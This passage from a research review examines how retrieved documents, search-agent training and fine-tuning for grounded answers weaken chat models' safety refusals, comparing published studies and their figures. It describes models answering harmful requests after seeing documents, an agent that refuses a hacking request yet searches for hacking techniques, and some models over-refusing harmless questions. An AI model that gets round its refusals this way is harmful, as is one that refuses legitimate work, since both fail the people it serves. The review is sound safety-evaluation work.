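Fraser and colleagues also measured the effect of chance by fine-tuning the small Llama model on Dolly five times, changing only the random seed. After four passes, the share of harmful requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Differences of two or three points between single runs, which most of these studies report, are therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed refusals. The larger losses on GSM8K and TeleData are well outside that range.

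Safety loss also depends on the choice of model, but strong initial refusals don't guarantee that a model will stay safe. In the *DataRx* experiments, Mistral lost safety even at the low rate. Its developers had given it much weaker refusals than Llama's, and it answered 65.5% of the DirectHarm4 requests before fine-tuning. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues infer that weak initial safety leads to greater losses. In the GSM8K results, however, Llama-2-7B started with the lowest harmful-response rate of the four models and had the largest increase.

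No study has varied answer length alone under training settings that cause a loss of refusals. The two BoolQ versions differ in answer length, but the training was so gentle that none of the data sets caused a loss, so an effect of length could not have shown up. In other comparisons, the data sets differ in other ways too. PubMedQA, whose answers can be a single word, weakened the Llama models' refusals less than GSM8K, whose answers include worked steps. But ChatDoctor, whose answers are full medical advice, had almost no effect on refusals.

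### The prompt format at test time

Developers normally use the same template, the fixed text that surrounds each user's message, for training and deployment. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K with five templates, tested each model with all five, and found that using the same template for both gave the worst results.

When training and testing used the same template, the share of DirectHarm4 requests that the model answered rose to 11.00% with a plain template and to 46.42% with the one Qi and colleagues had used. Including Meta's recommended safety instructions in both training and testing did not help. With those instructions, the untuned model answered none of the requests and the tuned model answered 18.08%. When the researchers trained with the plain template and added the safety instructions only at test time, the model answered 1.08%. Its accuracy in mathematics fell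 from 33.51% to 30.00%. The researchers recommend this arrangement, although they do not claim to understand why it works.

Eiras and colleagues may have missed some of this effect if they did not put the harmful requests in the training format. A document assistant has to use that format at deployment because it needs the passages in its prompt. Its developer could still add safety instructions only at deployment, but Lyu and colleagues did not test that with documents.

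The content of a harmful request can also resemble the training data. Lyu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write 100 requests that begin like a school mathematics problem and end by asking for a social media post that encourages something dangerous. In one, a man works out how much beer to buy for a party and then wants a post that turns the party into a drunk-driving competition. With the plain template, the original model responded harmfully to 4% of these requests, and the model tuned on GSM8K did so for 22%, twice its rate on DirectHarm4. The requests cover only one kind of harm, but the results show that a narrow task can weaken refusals most for requests that look like the task.

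## The case that the documents, not the training, lower refusals

Chat models can lose some of their refusals without fine-tuning. Several groups of researchers have put documents into the prompts of ordinary chat models and found that the models then answered harmful requests they had refused before. A developer who tunes a model to read documents, connects it to a search system and sees it answer harmful requests may therefore be blaming the training for an effect of the documents. To find out which is responsible, the developer has to test the original model with the same documents in its prompt, which is cell B of the four-cell comparison.

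### Eleven chat models and Wikipedia

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, asked eleven models 5,592 harmful questions. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma. In one condition, they told the model to use only its own knowledge. In another, they gave it the five passages that best matched a keyword search of about 20 million Wikipedia passages, and told it to use only those. Meta's classifier Llama Guard 2 labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

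Eight of the eleven models gave many more unsafe answers with documents than without. Llama-3-8B's harmful-response rate rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of harm categories in which it gave unsafe answers rose from 7 to all 16. The rates hardly changed when the researchers let the models use their own knowledge as well as the documents.

To check whether the search had simply found harmful passages, the researchers had two models look for harmful answers in the passages and then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. Only 5.3% of the sets of five passages contained one. The table gives harmful-response rates for seven of the models, and its last three rows are the models that documents affected least.

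| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Documents with a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful passages raise the rate of unsafe answers far more than safe passages do. But searches return harmful passages so rarely that 81.8% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers came with safe passages.

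An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and found two patterns. Sometimes a model put harmless information to a harmful use. When asked for a guide to escaping the police in a car chase, one model turned a passage about police GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to evade pursuit. In other cases the model added harmful material from its own memory, despite being instructed not to.

They suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse a harmful request that appears alone, and that a request to summarise sources looks too different to trigger a refusal. Once the model starts to answer, it draws on everything it learned in training. They did not test this, but it fits the argument of Qi, Panda and colleagues that safety training mostly affects an answer's first few tokens.

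### The three factors

An and colleagues name three things that affect how safe a model is with documents: its safety without them, the safety of the documents, and how well it can use documents. Apart from Gemma, the models ranked in much the same order of safety with and without documents. The table shows the effect of the documents' safety.

Gemma's low rate of harmful responses when given documents is weak evidence that it is safe, because it also often failed to answer harmless questions. The researchers gave each model 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the supplied passages. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often wrongly claiming that the passages held nothing relevant. No other model refused more than 5%.

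Documents do not make every attack easier. An and colleagues used automated methods to find text strings that made Llama-3-8B answer requests it normally refuses. Most strings that worked without documents failed when the prompt contained documents.

### Agents with a search tool

In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) turned five models into agents by giving them a tool to search Wikipedia or the web, without further training. The models were GPT-4o-mini and four open models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers also tested "uncensored" copies of the open models, from which other developers had removed the internal signal for refusal.

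Refusals fell in every agent. On 200 unsafe prompts from XSTest, Qwen2.5-3B refused 96% as a plain chat model, 68% with Wikipedia and 55% with one of the web agents. GPT-4o-mini went from 96% to 85% and 89%, respectively. Refusals fell less in larger models on this test. In the Gemma 3 family, they fell from 99% to 68% for the smallest model and from 100% to 94% for the largest, a 27-billion-parameter model. On SafeArena, a set of 250 harmful web tasks, the largest model's refusals still fell from 91% to 70%. Adding safety instructions to the agents' prompts usually recovered only part of the loss.

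A lower refusal rate did not always mean much more harm. Llama 3.2 3B refused 98% of the XSTest prompts as a chat model and 86% with Wikipedia, yet its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to 4.81 out of 5. Yu and colleagues also conclude that agents often behave less safely than uncensored models without search. That conclusion fits their tests on social stereotypes better than their tests on harmful requests, where the uncensored model had the lowest refusal rate in every main experiment. However, an additional agent that searched Wikipedia by vector similarity refused 36% of the SafeArena tasks, compared with 54% for the uncensored model.

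The researchers claim that the loss of safety is "largely independent of retrieved context itself". They tested three Wikipedia agents built on Llama 3.2 3B. The first retrieved a single document, the second made four searches and took ten documents from each, and the third did the same with better search queries. On a separate fact-checking test, the better queries raised the share of relevant documents found from 16.8% to 49.7%. Refusals dropped when the researchers added a single document, and changed little with more documents or better queries.

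The number of documents and the quality of the search made little difference to one small model, but the content of the documents may still have mattered. All three agents searched for material on the harmful request, so most of what they found was probably on its topic, and Yu and colleagues did not test unrelated documents. The agents' prompts also contained instructions to search and summarise, which the researchers suggest may have overridden the safety training.

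### Four conditions for the same question

Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, supplied the documents directly, so that the quality of the search could not affect the results. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer. The full set has 987, and they ran their experiments on a balanced set of 346, with at most 20 questions for each of 20 kinds of harm, from fraud to chemical weapons and self-harm. They put each question to the model in four conditions:

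- with no documents;
- with an article that contains at least part of the answer;
- with two or three articles on the same topic that do not contain the answer;
- with one to three harmless articles on unrelated subjects, such as climate change and birds.

The researchers told the model to use only its own knowledge in the first condition and only the documents in the other three. Another model checked the articles, and the researchers kept a question only if the answer article helped and the on-topic articles did not.

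They measured accuracy and harm separately. For accuracy, Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a reference answer and marked it correct if it conveyed the specific information, even if it also included warnings. Its marks matched those of human annotators on 95 to 96 of 100 responses. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered accurately. The last column gives each model's accuracy on harmless questions from a different test, when one of the documents contained the answer.

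| Model | Harmful, no documents | Harmful, answer supplied | Harmful, on-topic documents | Harmful, random documents | Harmless, answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% | 90.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% | 87.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% | 84.4% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% | 91.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% | 82.4% |

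Giving models the article with the answer raised their accuracy on harmful questions by 31 to 67 percentage points. Qwen answered about 55 of the 346 questions correctly from memory and about 287 with that article. Other on-topic documents lowered accuracy for three models and raised it by about eight questions for Phi and five for Qwen. With random documents, no model answered more than 3.2% of the questions correctly.

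### Judged harm

Accuracy does not determine whether an answer to a harmful question is harmful, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser ran three safety classifiers on every response and counted it as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The unsafe rates were lower than the accuracy figures. Some accurate answers only described historical events. Others gave real detail but said it was for educational purposes, and the classifiers let them pass.

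All five models had their highest judged harm rate when a document contained the answer and their lowest when the documents were random. With on-topic documents, the rates for Gemma, Llama and Ministral were roughly the same as without documents, or lower. Phi's rate was slightly higher than without documents but still very low. Qwen's was clearly higher, even though its accuracy had risen by only 1.4 points.

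In one example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic documents, it answered that they did not contain the details but still listed considerations for dispersing the agent. The list did not match the reference answer, so it would not count as accurate, but it was still an attempt to help. With random documents, the model answered only that they did not contain the information.

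The random condition is the safest of the four because many of the responses were inability responses, not because refusals held up. Phi refused a question about causing fatal car accidents on safety grounds when it had no documents, but when it had documents about gardening, it replied that they did not cover the subject. The model was told to use only the documents, which gave it nothing to answer from, so this condition cannot show whether it would have refused otherwise.

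The three classifiers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.66 for each pair (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The general pattern across conditions was similar for all three, so the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than any single rate. Letting a classifier read the documents as well can make the measurement less reliable. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) reports that even one retrieved document significantly changed classifiers' judgments, so a context effect measured this way may partly reflect a change in how the classifier judges.

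### Why the three studies disagree

An and colleagues found that safe documents are enough to make most models less safe. Yu and colleagues concluded that retrieval makes models less safe regardless of what it returns. Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that documents without the answer had little effect on most models, and that unrelated documents made every model safer.

Part of the gap may come from how each study defined a safe document. An and colleagues treated a set of passages as unsafe only when two models both found a harmful answer in it, so passages with part of an answer could have ended up in the safe group. Indira Saravanan and Fraser removed any on-topic set that contained even part of the answer. In their data, 42.2% of the documents in the answer condition gave only a partial answer, and models still used them.

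The questions also differ. Many in the earlier study asked a model to write something, such as a misleading speech about climate change, which it can do with any passage on the subject. The newer benchmark asks for specific facts, which on-topic documents don't supply, and leaves out requests to generate harmful content. Each result could be right for its own kind of request.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser take the random condition as evidence that long prompts alone do not make models unsafe. That is harder to accept because their random documents may have been short. In the one complete example they print, the random articles total about 8,300 characters and the on-topic ones about 33,900.

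Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LongSafety*, tested much longer prompts, giving 16 models 1,543 harmful instructions, each with documents averaging 5,424 words on the same subject. Llama-3.1-8B responded safely to 74.2% of the instructions without the documents and 13.4% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.0% to 76.8%. They report that the documents' relevance and length both add to the risk. Their scoring exaggerates the drop, though, because a model passed a case with documents only if it responded safely both when the instruction came before the documents and when it came after.

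Documents can also make a model refuse more. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with mixtures of harmless and harmful passages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Purely harmless passages barely affected a Llama model's refusals, but the refusal rate rose with the number of harmful passages. Some of these refusals may be statements that the question could not be answered, which the judge's categories also covered. Even so, harmful passages seem to make Llama models more likely both to answer harmful questions and to refuse harmless ones.

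The studies' findings are most consistent on the effect of topic. Passages that contain the answer raise the rate of harmful responses in almost every model. Passages on the same topic raise it in some models and for some kinds of request, and no study found that unrelated passages raise it. None of the three main studies tested a leading commercial model released in 2026, so the size of the effect in current products is unknown.

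### Whether better readers give more harmful answers

If this view is right, a developer can badly misjudge the effect of grounding tuning by choosing the wrong baseline. Suppose someone tunes Qwen-2.5-7B, gives it an article that contains the answer and finds that it answers 85% of the harmful questions accurately. The original model answers 82.9% when given the same article, so the training added about two points. A developer who instead compared the tuned model with the original model without documents, at 15.9%, would attribute a rise of about 69 points to the training.

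Grounding tuning could still make matters worse, because it aims to make a model better at using passages, and such a model may also use harmful passages better. Indira Saravanan and Fraser expected to see this across their five models but found the opposite. When the answer was supplied, accuracy on harmless questions and accuracy on harmful ones had a correlation of −0.70. Phi-4 was the best at harmless questions and gave the fewest accurate answers to harmful ones.

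Five models are too few to settle the question. If the two kinds of accuracy were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, would still occur by chance about one time in five. The models also all read well, with accuracy on harmless questions ranging only from 82.4% to 91.9%.

In An and colleagues' data, the correlation between accuracy on harmless questions and the harmful-response rate with harmful documents depends heavily on one model, Gemma. It is about −0.69 across the other ten models, close to the newer result, but about −0.06 when Gemma is included. Gemma had low accuracy on harmless questions and rarely gave harmful answers.

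Neither correlation shows what happens when a developer improves one model's reading. Different companies gave these models different amounts of safety training, and a company that trains a model to read well may also train it to refuse well. Grounding tuning usually improves only the reading, so the comparison between models is weak evidence that the tuning is safe. Gemma is a reason for caution, because if a model seems safe due to failing to use documents, training it to use them could remove that protection without changing its willingness to refuse.

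The effect should also depend on the model and the training data. Ministral already answered 90.7% of the harmful questions accurately when it had the right article, so tuning could not raise that rate much. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4 answered about 41%, which leaves far more room for refusals to fall. Training on inability responses might stop the behaviour Qwen showed with on-topic documents, whereas RAFT, which omits the golden document from some examples, could encourage it.

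## Tests on models trained to search and answer

Two groups of researchers have trained chat models to search for documents and answer from them, then compared the trained models' responses to harmful requests with those of the originals. These experiments come closest to testing whether training for grounded answers weakens refusals. In one, harmful answers usually became more common after training, but giving the models a search tool had already caused a larger increase. In the other, refusals of plain harmful requests barely changed. Both groups used reinforcement learning, so their results may not apply to models trained on fixed documents and target answers.

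### How the training works

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that both experiments follow. The prompt tells the model to reason first and to write a search query between two markers whenever it lacks a fact. Software runs the query against a copy of Wikipedia and inserts the three best passages into the text. The model reads them, reasons again, and either searches again or writes its final answer between a different pair of markers. For the Oberoi question, the model might search for the family's hotel company, find The Oberoi Group, search for the group's head office and answer "Delhi".

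The reward depends only on that final answer. It is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, so "New Delhi" would earn nothing. The training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EM}(a_{\text{pred}}, a_{\text{gold}})\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where EM is the exact-match reward, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the one that training started from. The second term is a penalty for diverging from the reference model, and β sets its strength.

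The experiments use two algorithms, which differ in how they measure whether a response did better than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network to estimate the expected reward. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same question and compares each response's reward with the group's average.

A finished response mixes the model's own text with passages from the search engine. Jin and colleagues leave the passages out of the loss, a step called masking, because training would otherwise change how likely the model is to generate them. With masking, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 43.1% accuracy over seven sets of questions, compared with 34.3% without it. Simple retrieval with no training scored 30.4%.

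The reward does not measure safety. Every training question is harmless and has a short reference answer, so a refusal always scores 0. A response saying that the model cannot answer also scores 0, even when the search engine has returned nothing useful. The divergence penalty favours the original model's behaviour, but the algorithm computes it only on the harmless training questions.

### Harmful answers before and after training

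Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, compared four systems built on the same chat models. They did so to motivate a method that mixes safety examples into the training, but the comparison is useful in its own right. The systems were:

- the chat model alone;
- simple retrieval, which searches for the user's exact request and pastes the results into the prompt;
- an untuned agent, which can make up to three searches of its own;
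- the same agent after PPO training for answer accuracy only, on 79,168 question-and-answer pairs from TriviaQA and HotpotQA.

They tested each system on 919 requests from the Redteaming Resistance Benchmark (RRB), 313 from StrongREJECT and 500 from WildTeaming, which uses role play and other tricks to get past refusals. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, labelled each response safe or unsafe. The table gives the harmful-response rates for the two models they tuned, with effects in percentage points.

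| Model and requests | Chat model (A) | Simple retrieval | Untuned agent (B) | Tuned agent (D) | Context effect (B − A) | Training effect (D − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B, RRB | 29.8% | 50.9% | 39.8% | 51.4% | +10.0 | +11.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, StrongREJECT | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% | 63.5% | +21.4 | +10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, WildTeaming | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.5% | 88.6% | +0.5 | +1.1 |
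| Qwen-2.5-7B, RRB | 16.2% | 44.3% | 29.1% | 32.4% | +12.9 | +3.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, StrongREJECT | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% | 36.3% | +13.0 | +9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, WildTeaming | 81.7% | 87.3% | 83.9% | 87.3% | +2.2 | +3.4 |

On StrongREJECT, the 7B model gave harmful answers to about 45 of the 313 requests as a plain chat model. With a search tool but no further training, it gave about 85 harmful answers, a context effect of 13.0 percentage points. After training, it gave about 114, a training effect of another 9.0 points. The search tool therefore accounts for more than half of the total rise of 22.0 points.

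On RRB and StrongREJECT, the context effect was larger than the training effect in three of the four comparisons. Both effects were small on WildTeaming because its jailbreaks already worked on the chat models more than 80% of the time.

Zhan and colleagues describe untuned agents as up to twice as harmful as their base models, and tuned agents as up to three times as harmful. In their detailed results, however, the largest ratio for a tuned agent is about 2.5, for the 7B model on StrongREJECT. One untuned model, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B, exceeded the twofold figure, going from 1.9% on StrongREJECT to 11.2% as an agent. That is nearly six times as high, but an increase from only about 6 requests to 35.

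The choice of baseline can reverse the apparent effect of training. On RRB and StrongREJECT, the 7B model with simple retrieval gave more harmful answers than the tuned agent. A company that replaced a simple retrieval system with the tuned agent would see harmful answers fall, and could wrongly conclude that the training had made the model safer.

The experiment did not test the tuned model without a search tool (cell C), and its estimate of the context effect includes the effect of the agents' search instructions. Every prompt, including the plain chat one, told the model to support "ANY user instruction", which may have weakened refusals in all conditions.

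### How firm the training effect is

The size of the training effect depends on which model judges the responses. Zhan and colleagues labelled 192 responses by hand and found that GPT-OSS-20B's labels matched theirs on 89.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4's matched on 94.3%. Rescoring the 7B agents with Claude reduced the training effect from 3.3 to 2.5 points on RRB, from 9.0 to 5.2 on StrongREJECT and from 3.4 to 0.3 on WildTeaming. All three are still increases, but only the StrongREJECT increase is much larger than the variation between runs. They did not repeat this check for the 3B model, whose increases were larger on RRB and StrongREJECT.

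Zhan and colleagues also trained the 7B agent for accuracy with a different algorithm, GRPO. This reversed the result, leaving the agent less harmful than the untuned one on all three sets.

| Requests | Untuned agent | Tuned with PPO | Tuned with GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRB | 29.1% | 32.4% | 23.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 27.3% | 36.3% | 20.0% |
| WildTeaming | 83.9% | 87.3% | 78.8% |

The two tuned agents scored about the same on TriviaQA, 54.9% for PPO and 54.7% for GRPO, so the difference in safety doesn't come from one of them failing to learn the task. One possible cause is the penalty for diverging from the original model. Zhan and colleagues made it five times as strong for GRPO because that training was less stable, and they added a second term that discourages large drops in the probability of some tokens. If the accuracy-only run used the same settings, GRPO may have kept the model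 closer to its original refusal behavior. That would not explain why the GRPO agent became safer than before training.

PPO training also made the 7B agent less likely to refuse harmless requests that sound risky. On 300 such prompts from OR-Bench, its refusal rate fell from 5.4% to 1.0%. Harmful answers rose on the other test sets, so it seems more likely that the model became less prone to refuse in general than that it got better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

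These results don't fit well with the idea that benign fine-tuning weakens refusals mainly when the original model would have refused the training prompts. A chat model would refuse hardly any trivia questions on safety grounds, yet the 3B model's harmful-response rate rose by about 11 points on two test sets. The training teaches the model to keep searching until it has an answer, and that habit could carry over to harmful questions without any change in how the model judges them.

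### What the models search for

Agents can do harm through their choice of queries. Zhan and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B label each query as safe or unsafe. Queries for step-by-step instructions for a crime counted as unsafe, while queries for news, history or general safety advice usually counted as safe. On RRB and StrongREJECT, harmful answers were rarest when an agent did not search and most common when at least one of its queries was unsafe. Across all the agents, the correlation between searching and harmful answers was 0.75.

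Training made the 7B agent search more often, and a larger share of its searches were unsafe. After PPO training, it searched in response to 72.8% of the RRB requests and 68.6% of the StrongREJECT ones. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent may start with a harmless aim, such as explaining the legal consequences of kidnapping, find a court case that describes how the crime was committed, and repeat the details.

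The correlation between searching and harmful answers doesn't establish that searching causes them, because an agent that is going to refuse has little reason to search. Blocking the searches is a better test. When the researchers skipped every unsafe query, the tuned 7B agent's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT fell from 36.3% to 31.1%, still above the untuned agent's 27.3%. Removing unsafe documents from the results lowered the tuned agent's rate only to 35.2%.

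For the 3B model on RRB, blocking unsafe queries left 10.7 of the 11.6 points of the training effect. Most of the loss of refusals must therefore come from something other than unsafe searches, such as the model being more likely to answer from memory or from harmless passages. A filter on queries or documents would prevent only part of the loss.

### A study in which refusals mostly survived

In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025) trained instruction-tuned Qwen-2.5 models (7, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and a Llama-3.2 model (3 billion). The training questions came from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries. The models searched either a local copy of Wikipedia or the web through Google.

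The training reward was more lenient than the one in Search-R1. A correct answer in the required format earned 1, but a wrong answer still earned at least 0.2 if the model had reasoned, searched and answered in the right order. The training therefore rewarded the model for searching on every question, whether or not the search helped.

The researchers tested the models on 871 harmful instructions from four public benchmarks. Another language model, Prometheus-2, gave three scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, with higher scores safer. Refusal measures how firmly the tested model declines, answer safety measures how harmless the whole response is, and search safety measures how harmless each query is. The table compares the original models with the trained ones.

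| Score | Search | Qwen-2.5-7B, original | Qwen-2.5-7B, trained | Llama-3.2-3B, original | Llama-3.2-3B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Local | 91.8 | 92.5 | 96.2 | 97.1 |
| Refusal | Web | 95.8 | 91.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 |
| Answer safety | Local | 92.5 | 89.5 | 96.9 | 96.2 |
| Answer safety | Web | 95.0 | 91.0 | 97.2 | 96.2 |
| Search safety | Local | – | 72.3 | – | 41.3 |
| Search safety | Web | – | 64.7 | – | 37.5 |

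Yang and colleagues conclude that the trained models inherit the originals' refusals, citing the local-search scores. The web scores support this conclusion a little less strongly. Qwen's refusal score fell by 4.7 points, equivalent to about 41 of the 871 requests going from complete refusal to full compliance. Answer safety fell in all four comparisons, by between 0.7 and 4.0 points. Each model was trained only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

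Search safety scores were much lower than refusal scores, especially for Llama, which sent harmful queries for 57.1% of the requests when it had web search. The trained 14-billion-parameter Qwen scored 94.5 for refusal and 22.8 for search safety. A model can refuse a request and still search for harmful material, as when the trained Qwen refused to help hack a bank's website, offered advice on testing such sites instead, and then searched for common hacking techniques. The detailed results don't include search safety scores for the original models on these plain requests, so it is unclear from them how much of this behavior comes from training.

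The researchers attribute the harmful queries to a conflict between two kinds of training. Instruction tuning teaches a model to turn a harmful request into a safe one, for instance by looking up the consequences of money laundering instead of the method. Search training rewards queries that closely match the question, because those find the answer. The researchers also report that search training made the models more vulnerable to adversarial prompts than the originals, and that the effect was larger with GRPO than with PPO.

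Several differences could explain why Zhan and colleagues found larger losses. Their chat models started out less safe, giving harmful answers to 14% to 31% of the StrongREJECT and RRB requests, while Yang and colleagues' models began close to complete refusal. The requests also differed, and Lyu and colleagues' mathematics experiments showed that a loss can appear on one set of harmful requests but not on another. The judge may also have missed some harm. In a check of 100 responses, human raters scored answer safety 5 points lower than Prometheus-2 did, and Prometheus-2 sometimes passed harmful content that was phrased neutrally. A model that summarises documents is likely to phrase harmful content neutrally.

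### Rewards compared with target answers

Even if training with rewards for correct answers does little damage to refusals, training on written target answers (supervised fine-tuning) may do more. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on mathematics and code, with no search or documents. Averaged across several models and five sets of harmful prompts, the harmful-response rate fell by 3.2 points after training with rewards and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning.

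They offer a theoretical reason. Let r stand for a way of responding to a prompt x, and g(r) for the probability that it earns the reward. The model that best satisfies the training objective responds in the way r with probability

$$p^{*}(r \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(r \mid x)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where p_ref is the original model's probability and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Training thus makes rewarded responses more common among those the model already gives. If safe and unsafe responses are equally likely to earn the reward, the share of safe ones stays the same.

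That condition is plausible for mathematics, where a correct solution has nothing to do with refusing. It is less plausible for search. Many harmful questions ask for a fact, and a model can answer them the same way it earns rewards on trivia, by finding a passage and reporting what it contains. The formula also treats each prompt separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so training on harmless questions can change its responses to harmful ones.

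The pooled average hides some losses because it is pulled down by two versions of a mathematics model that answered 62.6% of one prompt set harmfully before training and 52.6% and 38.0% afterwards. For Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with much stronger refusals, the rate on the same 1,000 prompts rose from 9.9% to 15.7% after training with rewards. This was a much smaller rise than in two models that other groups had made from it by supervised fine-tuning, which reached 27.5% and 50.3%.

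An experiment by Fraser and colleagues suggests a reason for the gap. They fine-tuned models on the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, using either the data sets' answers or answers the model had written. Harmfulness rose much less with the model's own answers, and on Dolly it fell slightly after one pass through the data before ending a little above the starting point. Reinforcement learning also trains a model only on text it has written. Document-question-answer data usually contain answers written by a person or another model, which are less familiar to the model being trained and so likely to change it more.

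### From searching to fixed documents

A brief search of preprints found no study that clearly measures refusals before and after supervised tuning on supplied documents, though one may exist. The PubMedQA results come closest among the question-answering experiments, but their training prompts may not have contained the abstracts.

The closest test of supervised fine-tuning with tools involves agents that act on websites or write code. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on records of harmless tasks. After training, Llama-3.1-8B completed 61.9% of harmful web tasks, up from 23.8%, and its refusal rate fell from 31.8% to 7.9%. All five models tested on harmful coding tasks, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, completed more of them and refused fewer.

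Part of the increase in completed harmful tasks probably reflects greater skill. After training, Qwen2.5-7B refused more of the harmful web tasks (12.7%, up from 3.2%) but still completed four times as many. A document assistant that becomes better at reading could also complete more harmful requests.

The opening words of the responses also changed. All of Llama's refusals on the web tasks had begun with "I cannot", and training made openings that started the task more likely. When the researchers forced the tuned model to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, so it had not lost the ability to refuse. With that opening, it also completed fewer than half as many harmless tasks as before. The same could happen in grounding tuning, although web and coding agents write actions rather than answers drawn from a passage.

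Supervised tuning on fixed documents avoids some risks of search training. The model doesn't choose its own queries, and a developer can include unanswerable questions paired with responses that say the model can't answer, which would score poorly under the exact-match reward. But supervised tuning usually lacks the penalty that keeps a reward-trained model close to the original, and its target answers come from outside the model. These differences suggest that supervised tuning would weaken refusals at least as much as search training does, but nobody has tested the two on the same questions and passages.

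The software around such a model typically searches for the user's own words, as the simple retrieval system did. Retrieval can make models refuse less even without tuning, as Yu and colleagues also found. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the untuned Qwen models gave more harmful answers with simple retrieval than when they chose their own searches. Zhan and colleagues trained only the agents, so the effect of tuning a model for simple retrieval remains unmeasured.

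## Training on passages that contradict what the model knows

Developers can train a model to follow a supplied passage over its own memory by using counterfactual contexts, which are passages that contradict what the model knows. In each example, the model learns to replace its original answer with the one in the passage. Refusals also come from earlier training, so teaching the model to set aside its knowledge might teach it to set aside its refusals. Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens, so the arguments on both sides are inferences from how developers build the data, the side effects researchers did measure, and studies of what happens inside the models.

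### Swapping the answer in the passage

Entity substitution replaces the answer in a passage with another of the same type, as Ju and colleagues' program does. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (2021) reports that enlarging the training set by a quarter with altered passages cut answers from memory to negligible levels. Accuracy on unaltered questions from outside the training data also improved, by 7% on one test and 4% on another.

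Automatically swapping the answer in a passage can produce absurd text. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) cites a program that made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Models gave the original answer more often when the replacement was more sensible. Tests with absurd swaps may therefore overestimate how often a model would follow a passage containing a realistic error.

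Li, Rawat and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models with Controllable Working Memory*, aimed for a model that follows relevant passages and ignores irrelevant ones. Their method, knowledge-aware fine-tuning, uses four kinds of example:

- a relevant passage, paired with the correct answer;
- an altered passage, paired with the altered answer;
- an irrelevant passage, paired with the answer the model gave from memory before training;
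- no passage, paired with that same remembered answer.

To create the altered passages, a language model generated a plausible false answer, and a program replaced every occurrence of the true answer with it. For example, a passage about the dissolution of the Warsaw Pact placed the final meeting in Russia instead of Hungary.

The largest model, with 540 billion parameters, followed altered passages 24 times as well as a version trained to give the true answer whether or not the passage supported it. Such mismatched training teaches a model to ignore passages. A 62-billion-parameter model trained that way followed 15% of altered passages. Removing the mismatched examples raised the figure to 52%, even with no altered passages in the training data. A developer who worries about counterfactual data can therefore get part of the benefit by cleaning ordinary data. RAFT creates the same kind of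 mismatch when it removes the golden document but keeps the answer.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the false answers. With no passage in the prompt, the largest model gave those answers 0.7% of the time after training and 0.6% before. They did not report testing refusals, and such a test would have shown little because they started from pretrained models that had not been trained as chat assistants.

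### Context-DPO, step by step

Bi and colleagues worked with chat models, which do refuse harmful requests. They built their data from chains of facts:

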